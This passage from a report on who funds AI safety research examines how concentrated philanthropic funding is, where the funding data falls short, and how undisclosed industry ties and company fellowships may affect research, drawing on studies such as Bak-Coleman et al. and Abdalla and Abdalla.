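A larger uncertainty is how many funders the bulletin leaves out. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. The bulletin lists only $566 million for 2025, although Longview's giving had more than doubled since 2024 and Coefficient's giving across all causes had grown by over 50%. Either Coefficient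 defined AI safety more broadly or the bulletin omits a lot of funding. If the real total for 2025 was $750 million, Coefficient's share was 55%.

The bulletin also counts grants for policy, training and events, so 72% is Coefficient's share of philanthropic giving to the field, which may differ from its share of research funding. It leaves out the costs that universities bear themselves. Coefficient pays universities at most 10% on top of a project's direct costs for overheads such as buildings and administration, and the university has to cover any overheads above that.

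Counting companies' in-house research could change Coefficient's 72% share of 2025 funding the most. A rough estimate from January 2025 put this spending at $32 million a year for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, combined. The figure is an assumed number of safety researchers multiplied by a typical salary, then doubled to cover other costs. Adding it would lower Coefficient's share only to 68%. But the estimate was based on no more than 40 safety researchers at any company, and it probably included too little for computing power. If companies spent $600 million, Coefficient's share would be 35%. Without public accounts of in-house spending, the 72% can't be read as a share of all AI safety research funding.

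### Donors behind the funds

The table treats each fund as a separate funder, but the same people give through several of them. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round for 2026, and Tallinn provided the other $34 million. The launch announcement for the first round of Lightcone Commons also listed $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Adding Moskovitz's total of about $34 million in the two funds to Coefficient's $1 billion would raise its share from 54% to 56%.

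That would still not be his and Tuna's share, because Coefficient also directs money from other donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the money from other donors more than doubled in 2025. To calculate concentration by donor, an outsider would need to know how much of that money went to AI safety.

The number of donors doesn't show how many people control the grants. A single donor can let many people make the decisions. Twelve part-time recommenders evaluated applications in SFF's 2026 round, so Moskovitz's gift supported projects that Coefficient's staff had not chosen. Longview advises many donors at once, and a field with dozens of donors could still depend on the judgement of two or three teams of advisers.

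### A history in 79 entries

A dataset of AI safety's history, released in 2026, covers a longer period than the bulletin, from 2005 to mid-2026. It contains 79 funding entries worth $763.6 million, which its author calls itemised grants. The largest funders are Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient ($176.8 million), the UK AI Security Institute ($159 million) and SFF ($144 million). The HHI for all the funders is about 0.15, far below the bulletin's 0.54 for 2025.

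Much of the difference comes from what the entries contain. An itemised grant is normally a single award to a named recipient, but SFF's $144 million is a sum of yearly totals, and many of the government entries are budgets for whole programmes. SFF and the governments together make up 63% of the $763.6 million. For Open Philanthropy, the author instead added up individual grants and missed many of them.

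The dataset has a second figure for Open Philanthropy, $304.5 million, which is the sum of its yearly totals up to 2024. Adding the two figures would count the same grants twice. Replacing the lower figure with the higher one raises Open Philanthropy's share from 23% to 34%. Also adding the bulletin's $409 million for 2025, which neither figure includes, would raise it to 55%. The dataset therefore shows low concentration largely because it is missing grants from the biggest funder.

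Even the yearly totals may be too low. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, AI policy researchers Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risk at $330 million by 2023. For 2024, the dataset records $28 million for technical safety research, while Open Philanthropy reported about $50 million.

Trends can depend on which record one uses. In the dataset, SFF's giving fell from $42.3 million in 2023 to $24 million in 2024, but according to SFF's own website, it rose from $33 million to $41 million. One possible reason is that grants from a round late in the year can count towards either year, depending on whether they are dated by recommendation or by payment.

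A single large grant can also look like a trend. Open Philanthropy's total rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was one grant to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff describe a long dispute over the grant. Critics argue that it helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so increased the risks. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Whether the $30 million belongs in a total for AI safety depends partly on which side is right.

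### Pledges and payments

The history dataset keeps pledges apart from grants, and the FTX Future Fund shows why. The fund was financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The dataset lists a pledge of about $160 million but only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants. A looser estimate of the fund's AI safety grants is $32 million. Counting the pledge as AI safety funding would therefore overstate the grants by a factor of five to nine. The fund also supported other causes, such as pandemic preparedness, so unpaid pledges don't explain the whole gap. Some recipients also had to return grant money during FTX's bankruptcy.

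The same problem affects current figures. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems not to have materialised. According to the bulletin, Inside Philanthropy reported in September 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation counts signed agreements towards its goal of $1 billion in a year, whether or not it has paid the money. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. Using $130 million instead of the expected $250 million would put Coefficient's share for 2026 at 58%.

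Pledges can also cover several years. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to the GTR fund over three to seven years, which could mean anywhere from about €7 million to €17 million a year. The chip company NVIDIA promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing power over five years. That would be $50 million a year if spread evenly, but the figure is NVIDIA's valuation of its own product, and the bulletin leaves it out of the table.

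Recommendations are more reliable than pledges, though funders sometimes revise them. SFF lowered the total for its 2026 round by about $1.4 million within two weeks of announcing it. Coefficient Giving reports that more than 99% of the grants it recommends are approved, so the gap between its recommendations and payments is small.

### Government and philanthropic money

The history dataset's author concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Over the whole period, the dataset's own entries show the opposite.

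| Source | Listed amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funders | $415 million | 54% |
| Governments | $339 million | 44% |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies | $9 million | 1% |

Governments dominate the entries for recent years, but the dataset has no yearly total for Open Philanthropy after 2024, the period when its giving was growing fastest. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient in 2025 alone, $409 million, is more than all the government entries combined.

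Those entries also cover several years of spending. Canada's $36.5 million is a five-year budget, and Australia's $19.7 million is a four-year budget. Even if governments had spent the entire $339 million between 2023 and 2025, they would have averaged $113 million a year, little more than a quarter of what Coefficient gave in 2025.

The claim is more plausible for 2023 itself, if we count announced funding. That April, the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That year, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million and SFF, by the dataset's count, gave $42 million. But the £100 million was the starting budget of a public body, which could spend much of it on its own staff and computing.

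The government total could well be higher than $339 million. That figure excludes ordinary science agency grants to university researchers who work on safety, and the institute's annual budget of about £50 million, which the dataset records separately from grants. Coefficient clearly gave more in 2025 than the new government programmes in the dataset. But nobody has yet added up the university grants, so it is unclear whether philanthropists as a group outspent governments on safety research.

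### Who pays for joint programmes

The dataset's $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute is the £100 million taskforce budget plus the Alignment Project, converted to dollars. This counts all of the Alignment Project as government money, although companies and philanthropic funders helped pay for it.

According to official pages, the UK AI Security Institute launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Britain and Canada. It later announced another £12 million and new partners. The government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists AISTOF and several venture and philanthropic funds among the backers. The new partners may not have provided all of the £12 million, since existing backers may have increased their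 contributions.

Some of the support comes as cloud computing credits. AWS offered up to £5 million of them, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research institute in the coalition. A researcher who used these credits would receive company support even if all the cash in the grant came from governments.

A database may also record a fund's size incorrectly. The UK government's public grants listing, *The Alignment Project*, describes a £15 million fund, while the UK AI Security Institute reports awards of over £27 million to more than 60 projects. A program that collected data only from the public listing would miss over £12 million.

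The grant agreement probably determines whom researchers thank. The UK AI Security Institute's *Example of DSIT AISI Grant Funding Agreement* is a contract with the British government's science and technology department, not with the individual backers of the Alignment Project. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the fund covers all eligible project costs, normally between £50,000 and £1 million, and pays the host institution directly. A university researcher would therefore most likely thank the Alignment Project or the institute rather than Anthropic or OpenAI.

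The US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme Safe Learning-Enabled Systems raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the programme's $20 million for 2023 and 2024. The NSF requires grantees to acknowledge its support and cite the award number, so their papers should mention the NSF, but they would mention Open Philanthropy only if the authors chose to. Anyone adding up both funders' records would count the $5 million twice, while anyone using only the papers would probably count it as government money.

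Money can pass through several organisations before it reaches a researcher. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. When the fund closed, it put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. A researcher who received some of this money might credit Lightcone Commons without knowing that part of the money could have come from Coefficient.

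Coefficient's own direct grants can be just as hard to trace. It tells grantees they may list it as a funder in their papers or leave it out. Because other bodies pay the grants, an author could also reasonably thank the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which a name-matching program would treat as an unrelated charity. The 120 conference papers that credit Open Philanthropy are therefore best read as a minimum count of the papers it supported.

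### Dependence on one funder

The simplest argument against such concentration is that the whole field suffers if the main funder gives less. If Coefficient had halved its giving in 2025, the bulletin's total would have fallen by 36%, compared with 5% if Longview, the next largest funder, had done the same. The collapse of FTX showed that a large funder can disappear within days.

Another argument is that a dominant funder's mistakes become the field's mistakes. Campos and Schiff write that steady funding on this scale let Open Philanthropy express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it holds a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy and says other donors could correct its blind spots. It admits, for example, that it was slow to act on its view that AI advances were raising the value of technical safety research, and it is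 glad AISTOF was already funding some of this work.

Some kinds of work are unlikely to get support from the main funder. Coefficient's largest donor, Good Ventures, declines some projects that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, and some conservative AI policy groups may not suit it. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists other gaps. Many think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell below Open Philanthropy's funding bar. According to 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy probably also underfunded technical safety nonprofits, partly because it had trouble hiring staff to assess them.

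Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want no single source to provide more than half of their money. Coefficient points out that this works like a matching scheme, because each extra dollar from another donor lets the grantee accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. It doesn't mention that if a grantee at its limit loses a dollar from a smaller donor, it may also have to give up a dollar from Good Ventures. Small donors can therefore matter more to an organisation than their share of its budget suggests.

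Defenders of concentrated funding can reply that a neglected field has to start with few donors. Campos and Schiff note that the first funders of work on extreme AI risks had no university programmes, qualifications or track records to guide them, so they had to back people without the usual signs of credibility. Few cautious donors would do that. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Coefficient Giving adds that companies have relatively weak commercial reasons to invest in safety, which leaves a gap for philanthropy.

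The figures partly support this reply. Without Coefficient, the HHI for 2025 would have been 0.25 instead of 0.54, but the listed funding would have been $157 million instead of $566 million. A lower HHI is an improvement only if it comes from new money or from more people making independent decisions.

The reply is less convincing now that the field is well known. Open Philanthropy began making large grants for AI safety about a decade ago, and public interest in AI has grown greatly since. Yet Manifund observed in its summer bulletin that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been active for a long time. Newly interested donors had not yet brought in much money. These donors may still find the work hard to judge, or they may assume Coefficient will pay for the best projects anyway.

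Coefficient is trying to recruit more donors. By October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety. It claimed that it could typically offer them projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in the field, meaning the last ones it considers worth making. This is its own estimate, and it has an interest in attracting donors. New donors would make the field less vulnerable to losing Good Ventures' money, but if they follow Coefficient's advice, they will do less to support work that it overlooks. Open Philanthropy said that the donors it advised on AI governance typically had other advisers too and were interested in only a narrow subset of its recommendations, which suggests some independence. It also said that each gave far less than it did.

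Small independent funders can influence what the largest one later supports. *Regranting in 2026* describes how four people with grantmaking budgets on Manifund's platform gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organisation that received Coefficient's $160 million grant. Manifund chose this success story from its own grants, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In a ranking of funders by dollars, the four people would get hardly any credit for their early decision, because almost all the money eventually came from Coefficient.

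## Financial ties that papers do not report

A researcher who held a Google grant two years ago may not mention it in her new paper, in which case software cannot extract it from the text. To find such ties, researchers match each author's name to evidence outside the paper. In earlier papers, she may have thanked a company, listed it as her employer or had its staff as co-authors. The company may have named her in a public list of awards. Her CV may show grants and consulting jobs that never led to a paper.

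Next, the researchers compare dates. Journals ask authors to disclose ties from the last few years, so an old internship may not count. A *disclosable tie* is past employment, funding or collaboration with a company that is recent enough for the journal's policy to require disclosure. Finally, the researchers check whether the paper reports the tie. Matching can link an author to the award of someone with the same name, and it misses grants that no public source mentions.

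### Social media research

The most thorough study of this kind is about social media, whose researchers also depend on companies for data and access. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, searched OpenAlex for articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They used shared references to pick out a core of 295 articles by 1,210 authors. They looked for each author's ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which all own social media platforms, using OpenAlex and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand against a second source.

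Each journal's policy determined how long a tie remained disclosable: three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. An article counted if at least one author had such a tie.

| Evidence of a tie | Share of the 295 articles |
|---|---|
| An author lists one of the companies as an employer | 8% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| A tie appears somewhere in the article | 20% |
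| At least one author has a disclosable tie | 49% |

Readers could therefore have identified fewer than half of the articles with ties. In 227 articles, the authors declared no competing interests, but about 95 of these articles (42%) had a disclosable tie. The share of articles with ties rose from 2020, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no clear sign that disclosure had improved.

The 49% partly reflects team size. Only 21% of the authors had a disclosable tie, but an article counts if any one of its authors had one. If ties were spread at random, 61% of articles with four authors would include at least one author with a tie (1 − 0.79⁴). The real figure is lower, probably because authors with ties often write together.

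Ties were also concentrated in a small share of authors. For each author, Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted the years in which the author had funding from a company or worked with its staff, then added up the years for all companies to get a total in *company-years*. An author with three years of ties to Meta and two to Google has five company-years, even if the years overlap. The average was 1.27 and the maximum 33. The top tenth of authors had 79% of all company-years, an average of about ten each.

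The Gini coefficient was 0.919, mostly because of the authors with no ties. If 79% of authors had zero company-years and the rest all had the same number, the coefficient would already be 0.79. Company-years also ignore the size of the support, so a year with one joint paper counts as much as a year with a million-dollar grant.

Authors with three or more articles in the corpus were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that few fully independent researchers regularly publish research about social media in top journals. Part of this pattern arises simply because researchers who publish more have more co-authors, and so more chances that one of them works for a company. The study can't show whether prominence attracts companies or company support makes researchers prominent.

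### Whether a joint paper is a tie

Collaboration was the most common type of tie, ahead of funding, while employment was fairly rare. The study counted a paper written with a company employee as a collaboration. A psychologist who published a paper on memory with a Microsoft scientist in 2021, and received no money, would therefore have a disclosable tie when she wrote about political posts on X for *Science* in 2024. A large joint project would give all its academic authors a tie.

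There is a reasonable case for counting such papers. Companies control the data and the platforms, so a researcher who has worked with their staff may hope to do so again and may hesitate to offend them. She may also have had free access to data worth far more than a small grant. But many readers will take "ties to industry" to mean money, and 49% is too high a figure for that. A count of only funding and employment ties would be lower, but outsiders can't easily calculate it because the authors have withheld the dataset, which would identify individuals.

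Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar mix of funding, collaboration and employment ties in the articles that reported a tie and in those that didn't. So the gap in disclosure doesn't arise only because scientists don't think of joint papers as competing interests.

The definition of a tie would matter even more in AI safety, because company staff often mentor outside researchers and write papers with them. Google DeepMind employees are authors on 107 of the safety papers in the 2026 conference dataset. If a joint paper counts as a tie, every outside co-author of those papers would have a tie to the company for several years.

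### Editors, reviewers and the missing grants

Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the articles. The 34% of these editors who had a disclosable tie handled 35% of the 167 articles, and none of the published articles mentions an editor's tie. Editors with ties handled work by their own recent co-authors in 11% of cases (only about six articles), while no editor without ties did so.

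Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe editors as nearly twice as likely as authors to have a tie. The comparison is uneven because they searched past papers and award lists for both groups, but searched CVs only for editors.

Public data revealed only 14% of the years in which editors' CVs showed company funding, with a margin of error from 5% to 25%. Meta accounted for 61% of the missing years and Google for 32%, although both publish lists of awards. A study of authors that relies on public data may therefore miss most company funding.

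It will miss fewer people than years, because one visible year is enough to reveal a tie. If each funded year had an independent 14% chance of appearing, the chance of finding someone with *n* funded years would be

1 − 0.86ⁿ

which is 36% for three years and 53% for five. The real chance is probably lower, since the years of a single grant tend to be visible or hidden together. The 14% also applies only to funding. Joint papers are public by nature, which may be one reason why collaboration looks like the most common tie.

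Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 49 of the articles named 82 reviewers, about 30% of whom had a recent tie. From this rate, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 80% of all articles had a tie through an author, an editor or at least one of two reviewers. The chance that at least one of two reviewers has a tie is 1 − 0.70², or 51%. They report 194 articles with a known author or editor tie, which would put the estimate at 83%, but their other percentages imply about 173, which gives 80%.

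The estimate depends on a few reviewers who agreed to be named, and it gives equal weight to very different ties, such as a reviewer's joint paper with a Google employee four years ago and an author's salary from Meta. The 80% is best read as the share of articles with some connection to a company at some point in their production, which is much weaker than company influence.

### The topics of the papers with ties

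Bak-Coleman and colleagues also asked whether papers with ties covered different topics from those without. They sorted the 295 articles into five groups of 31 to 82 articles by *bibliographic coupling*, which links two papers that cite the same sources. In three groups, on mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour, ties were about as common as in the whole corpus. Ties were unusually common in the group on misinformation sharing and scarce in the group on platform dynamics.

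The misinformation group tended towards experiments on why people share false headlines. The platform group dealt more with how networks are structured and behave, which is where one would look for harm from a platform's design. In their earlier paper, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues described how an industry can draw attention to other causes of a problem, as Coca-Cola did by funding research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. They argued that technology companies do something similar by supporting research on users' choices, such as studies of warning labels that nudge people not to share false content.

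The pattern fits that argument but has other possible explanations. Companies may have backed researchers who already studied misinformation. A small circle of authors accounts for most of the company-years, and collaborators tend to cite the same sources, so one or two productive teams could make up much of a group. Counting each team once would show how much the result depends on them. Researchers can also run experiments with headlines in online surveys, without the company's data, so dependence on access doesn't obviously explain the pattern.

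Articles with ties had about twice the impact of the others on average, in citations, news coverage and policy documents. But misinformation articles received half as many citations each as articles on platform dynamics. Because there were nearly twice as many misinformation articles, they had similar total citations to the platform dynamics articles and much more total public attention. If company support increased the number of misinformation papers, it may have shaped the field more through their number than through the appeal of each paper.

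### CVs of AI professors

Campaigners had matched academics to their corporate funding before researchers applied the method to AI. The Intercept's *Tech Money Lurks Behind Government Privacy Conference* (2016) drew on work by the Google Transparency Project, which investigated Google's links to academics. Only two of the papers at the conference disclosed a past or current financial connection to Google. The project's parent organization received money from Oracle, a rival of Google, and Google cited this to question the project's findings.

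In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, the first well-known study of AI researchers' financial ties, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the CVs and websites of 267 tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for money from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted any award or grant at any point in a professor's career.

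| Professors | Funded by a listed company | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The last row is the source of the often-quoted claim that 58% of AI ethics faculty take money from large technology companies. This group includes any professor with at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015. The 58% is 19 of the 33 professors whose funding is known. If the 16 with unknown funding are included, the share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

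The coding probably pushed the figure up. One mention of a Google award was enough to count a professor as funded, while a professor with no listed award counted as unfunded only if their CV was fairly complete, and otherwise as unknown. But Abdalla and Abdalla treated every published CV as complete, so any awards that professors left out would make the figure too low.

They also emphasise that ethics faculty had more company funding than computer scientists in general, but the share with such funding was the same among all professors who worked on AI. The companies seem to have funded AI research widely, and there is no sign in the table that they favoured people who wrote about ethics.

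A broader measure also counted company funding for doctoral or postdoctoral work and any job at a listed company, including internships and consulting. By this measure, 32 of the 33 ethics professors with known funding had a tie. This figure is hard to use because the measure treats a summer internship twenty years ago the same as a current grant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' limit of three to five years separates the two better.

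Abdalla and Abdalla also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on the social effects of AI. Of the 17 pieces they found, 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial link to one of the companies.

### The objections

The tobacco comparison drew the most criticism. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reports that academics at one conference rejected Abdalla and Abdalla's paper as "conspiratorial". Abdalla and Abdalla reply in the published version that they make no claim about intent. Internal documents revealed the tobacco companies' aims only after years of litigation, and no comparable set exists for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need money will adapt their questions to what a company is likely to fund, even if nobody at the company plans it.

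They acknowledge they chose tobacco partly to provoke a reaction. Early readers had told them that peer review would protect research from bias, and they found people took the problem more seriously when they imagined cigarette companies as the funders. They have a point about peer review, since medical journals had it too. But the comparison can't replace evidence about AI, and they concede that the harms of technology are less clear than those of smoking.

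A more basic objection is that a financial tie doesn't prove bias. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a blog post critical of the industry's role, grants that researchers with company money can still criticise the company, and that those without it can do questionable work. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare the papers of funded and unfunded professors, so their data can't show whether funding biased the research. Their 58% is the share of professors a company could have influenced. If the CVs are complete, it is an upper limit on the share actually influenced.

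Abdalla and Abdalla point out that the four universities are among the richest and best connected in the field. Professors elsewhere may have less company funding.

### Affiliations and extracted declarations

Later studies covered far more papers by using simpler evidence. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* counts any company affiliation listed on a paper as a conflict of interest. By this definition, the share of language-processing papers with a conflict stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. It ranged from 18% at workshops to 35% at EMNLP, one of the largest conferences in the field. Any reader can see these ties, and the study misses funding that affiliations don't show. For example, it would find no conflict for a professor who has a large Google grant but lists only a university affiliation.

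According to the same study, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences, did not require authors to declare conflicts, so leaving out a declaration broke no rule. This makes it harder to speak of disclosure failures in AI than in journals such as *Science*.

Language models can now collect declarations on a large scale. Gaur, Balalau and colleagues (2025), in *The Search for Conflicts of Interest*, built a system that extracts financial and other relations, including funding and collaborations, from papers and stores them in a database. They used it to compare declarations in two journals of toxicology and pharmacology. Such a database could show whether an author declared a company's funding in one paper but omitted it in another. Nobody seems to have applied the system to AI papers yet.

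### Support that money records miss

Company programmes for AI safety researchers provide many benefits that a search for grants would miss. The oldest is access to models. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company has given selected safety researchers access to its Claude models since 2022, before it sold them. An older Anthropic help page, *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*, required applicants to send a short research plan and links to their past alignment work. The company could therefore choose whom to help based on their topic and past work before the research began, and there would be no public record of the applicants it rejected.

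OpenAI subsidises access to its models for research on the risks and social effects of AI. It particularly encourages early-career researchers with little money to apply, and they would find it hardest to continue without the subsidy.

A researcher who thanks someone for "API credits" may have received them as a gift from an AI company or bought them from one with philanthropic money. For example, in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, BlueDot Impact reports 77 grants, most for computing and model credits and typically worth a few hundred dollars.

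Fellowships combine several kinds of support. The Anthropic Fellows programme pays $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, according to Anthropic's call for 2026 applicants. The total is about $32,000 a month, nearly half of it for computing. Fellows also get a mentor from the company's staff, and their projects have to fit Anthropic's research priorities. An acknowledgement of the programme in a paper does not show how much support the fellow received or who proposed the topic.

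The programme has grown quickly. Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 people in the first round and now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship.

Future jobs are harder to trace. If a fellow joins the company after doing the research, a search of her past would miss the tie, but a later CV would show it. Neither would identify a fellow who hoped for an offer and never got one, though that hope could have affected her choice of topic just as much.

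Equity leaves even less of a record. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list stock ownership among the ties they could not detect, along with consulting, board seats and unrestricted gifts. Suppose a researcher left an AI company four years ago and kept her shares. Her job ended too long ago to fall under NeurIPS's 36-month rule, but her savings still depend on the company's success. The shares would not appear in her affiliation, her acknowledgements or any grant database. She should arguably declare them under the same rule, but an outsider could not tell if she didn't.

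This support does not necessarily change what a researcher does. But in any comparison between "company-funded" and "independent" safety papers, the independent group will include many papers by people with credits, mentors or shares, which makes real differences between the groups harder to detect.

### Who paid for the studies

Several of the people who measure funding depend on money from organisations in their own data. BlueDot Impact supported the 2026 conference dataset with a small grant, and BlueDot itself has a large grant from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures lists the large grant as general support, so there is no way to tell whether any of it reached the dataset.

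According to its *Donate* page, the Emerging Technology Observatory belongs to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor in its top class, for gifts of $10 million or more. In a separate announcement, CSET names Open Philanthropy as its main funder and puts the total at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Google's charitable arm gave between $1 million and $10 million, and Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and the data company Scale AI gave smaller amounts.

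ETO's article on its safety count doesn't mention these donors, although the news outlet Semafor mentioned them when it reported on an earlier edition. The finding that safety makes up only about 2% of AI research would suit a funder who wants more safety research. However, ETO defines safety broadly, and a narrower definition would have suited such a funder better by producing an even smaller share. CSET says that policymakers' questions and its own staff determine its agenda, and it keeps an internal register of staff interests.

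Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose their own ties in detail. Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences that two of the researchers attended, and the same two belong to a research centre that has received money and cloud credits from Microsoft. Their method would miss the centre's funding because it is based on awards to individuals. The lead author declares no ties to social media companies.

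Mohamed Abdalla once interned at Google and received part of his funding from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. He would count as having a financial tie by the broader measure in his own study.

### A matching study for AI safety

No published study appears to have matched AI safety authors to outside evidence in this way, though much of the material for one is available. The conference dataset identifies the safety papers, and NeurIPS has a definite disclosure rule, so a researcher could compare each paper's final funding statement with what its authors had to disclose. A random sample of 400 papers would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

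The list of payers should include smaller AI firms, company fellowships and the main philanthropic funders as well as a few large companies, since an author may be just as reluctant to offend Coefficient Giving as Google. It should also have a separate category for pass-through funding.

Each type of tie should also have its own column: grants, jobs, joint papers, credits, mentoring and equity. Readers who don't count joint papers as ties could then leave them out. The researchers would also have to record dates, because a fellowship that ended before a project began raises different questions from a job offer that came after the project.

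The hardest part is measuring recall, the share of real ties that the public search finds. Researchers could ask a random subset of authors for full CVs or a confidential list of their ties, then check how many the search had found. If 40 of 100 such authors had company funding and the search had found 10 of them, recall would be 25%. If the search found company funding for 10% of all authors, the true share would then be closer to 40%. This correction works only if the authors who reply resemble those who don't, and people with ties they would rather not discuss may be the least likely to reply.

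## Whether research topics differ by funder or employer

Results from neighbouring fields are mixed. Industry-funded AI papers cite about as wide a range of fields as other AI papers, but social media papers whose authors have company ties concentrate on the sharing of misinformation. The largest comparison for AI safety, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), is by employer. It compares papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). It concludes that the companies concentrate on aligning and testing models before release and neglect the harms that models cause in use.

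### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so they added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They narrowed the resulting 9,439 papers on generative AI with a keyword search and then a language model, which left 1,178 on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Their definition of safety and reliability is broad, covering any work that identifies or reduces harms from AI or makes models more reliable, at any stage from development to use.

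The language model then used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of eight categories: alignment, testing and evaluation, interpretability, ethics and bias, privacy and security, AI agents, policy and governance, and risks after deployment. Strauss and colleagues adjusted the totals by fractional counting, which credits each institution according to its share of a paper's authors. After this adjustment, safety makes up about a sixth of the companies' generative AI research and an eighth of the universities'.

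Alignment and testing dominate the companies' safety papers and have grown quickly. Ethics and bias is much more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues write that only academics now pay attention to it, but their charts leave out any category in which an institution has fewer than ten papers. OpenAI and Anthropic have only 64 and 62 generative AI papers each after the adjustment, so about a seventh of either company's papers could be about bias without appearing in the charts.

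The figures on harms in use come from a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers. The percentages below are shares of each group's adjusted total, which is 3,578 papers for the universities and 1,527 for the companies.

| Area | Universities | Companies | Papers classed as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) | 38% |
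| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) | 18% |
| Accuracy, such as false statements and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) | 55% |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) | 94% |
| Any of these | 217 (6%) | 67 (4%) | |

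Both groups publish little on these subjects, and the difference between them is less than two percentage points.

### Whether the sample or the categories produce the gap

Medicine and finance account for most of the difference. The other six rows add up to 3.7% of the universities' papers and 3.4% of the companies'. Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools, whose doctors write about language models in hospitals as part of their ordinary work. Few company researchers are doctors. The main classification did not count most of the medical and finance papers as safety research. It would be fairer to compare the companies with the universities' computer science departments.

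The gap in misinformation research is harder to dismiss, since the universities' share is almost three times the companies'. But the companies' share of research on accuracy is twice the universities'. Companies have a commercial reason to study false statements and coding errors, which make their products less useful.

The categories also affect the result. Strauss and colleagues treat testing as work done before release, but they estimate that 15% to 35% of the testing papers deal substantively with models in use, with a similar share for companies and universities. The category for risks after deployment is defined to include persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user), but the language model put several papers on these subjects, some of them well cited, under alignment. Each paper could have only one label, so a study of sycophancy that also proposed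 a training fix had to go under either deployment risks or alignment.

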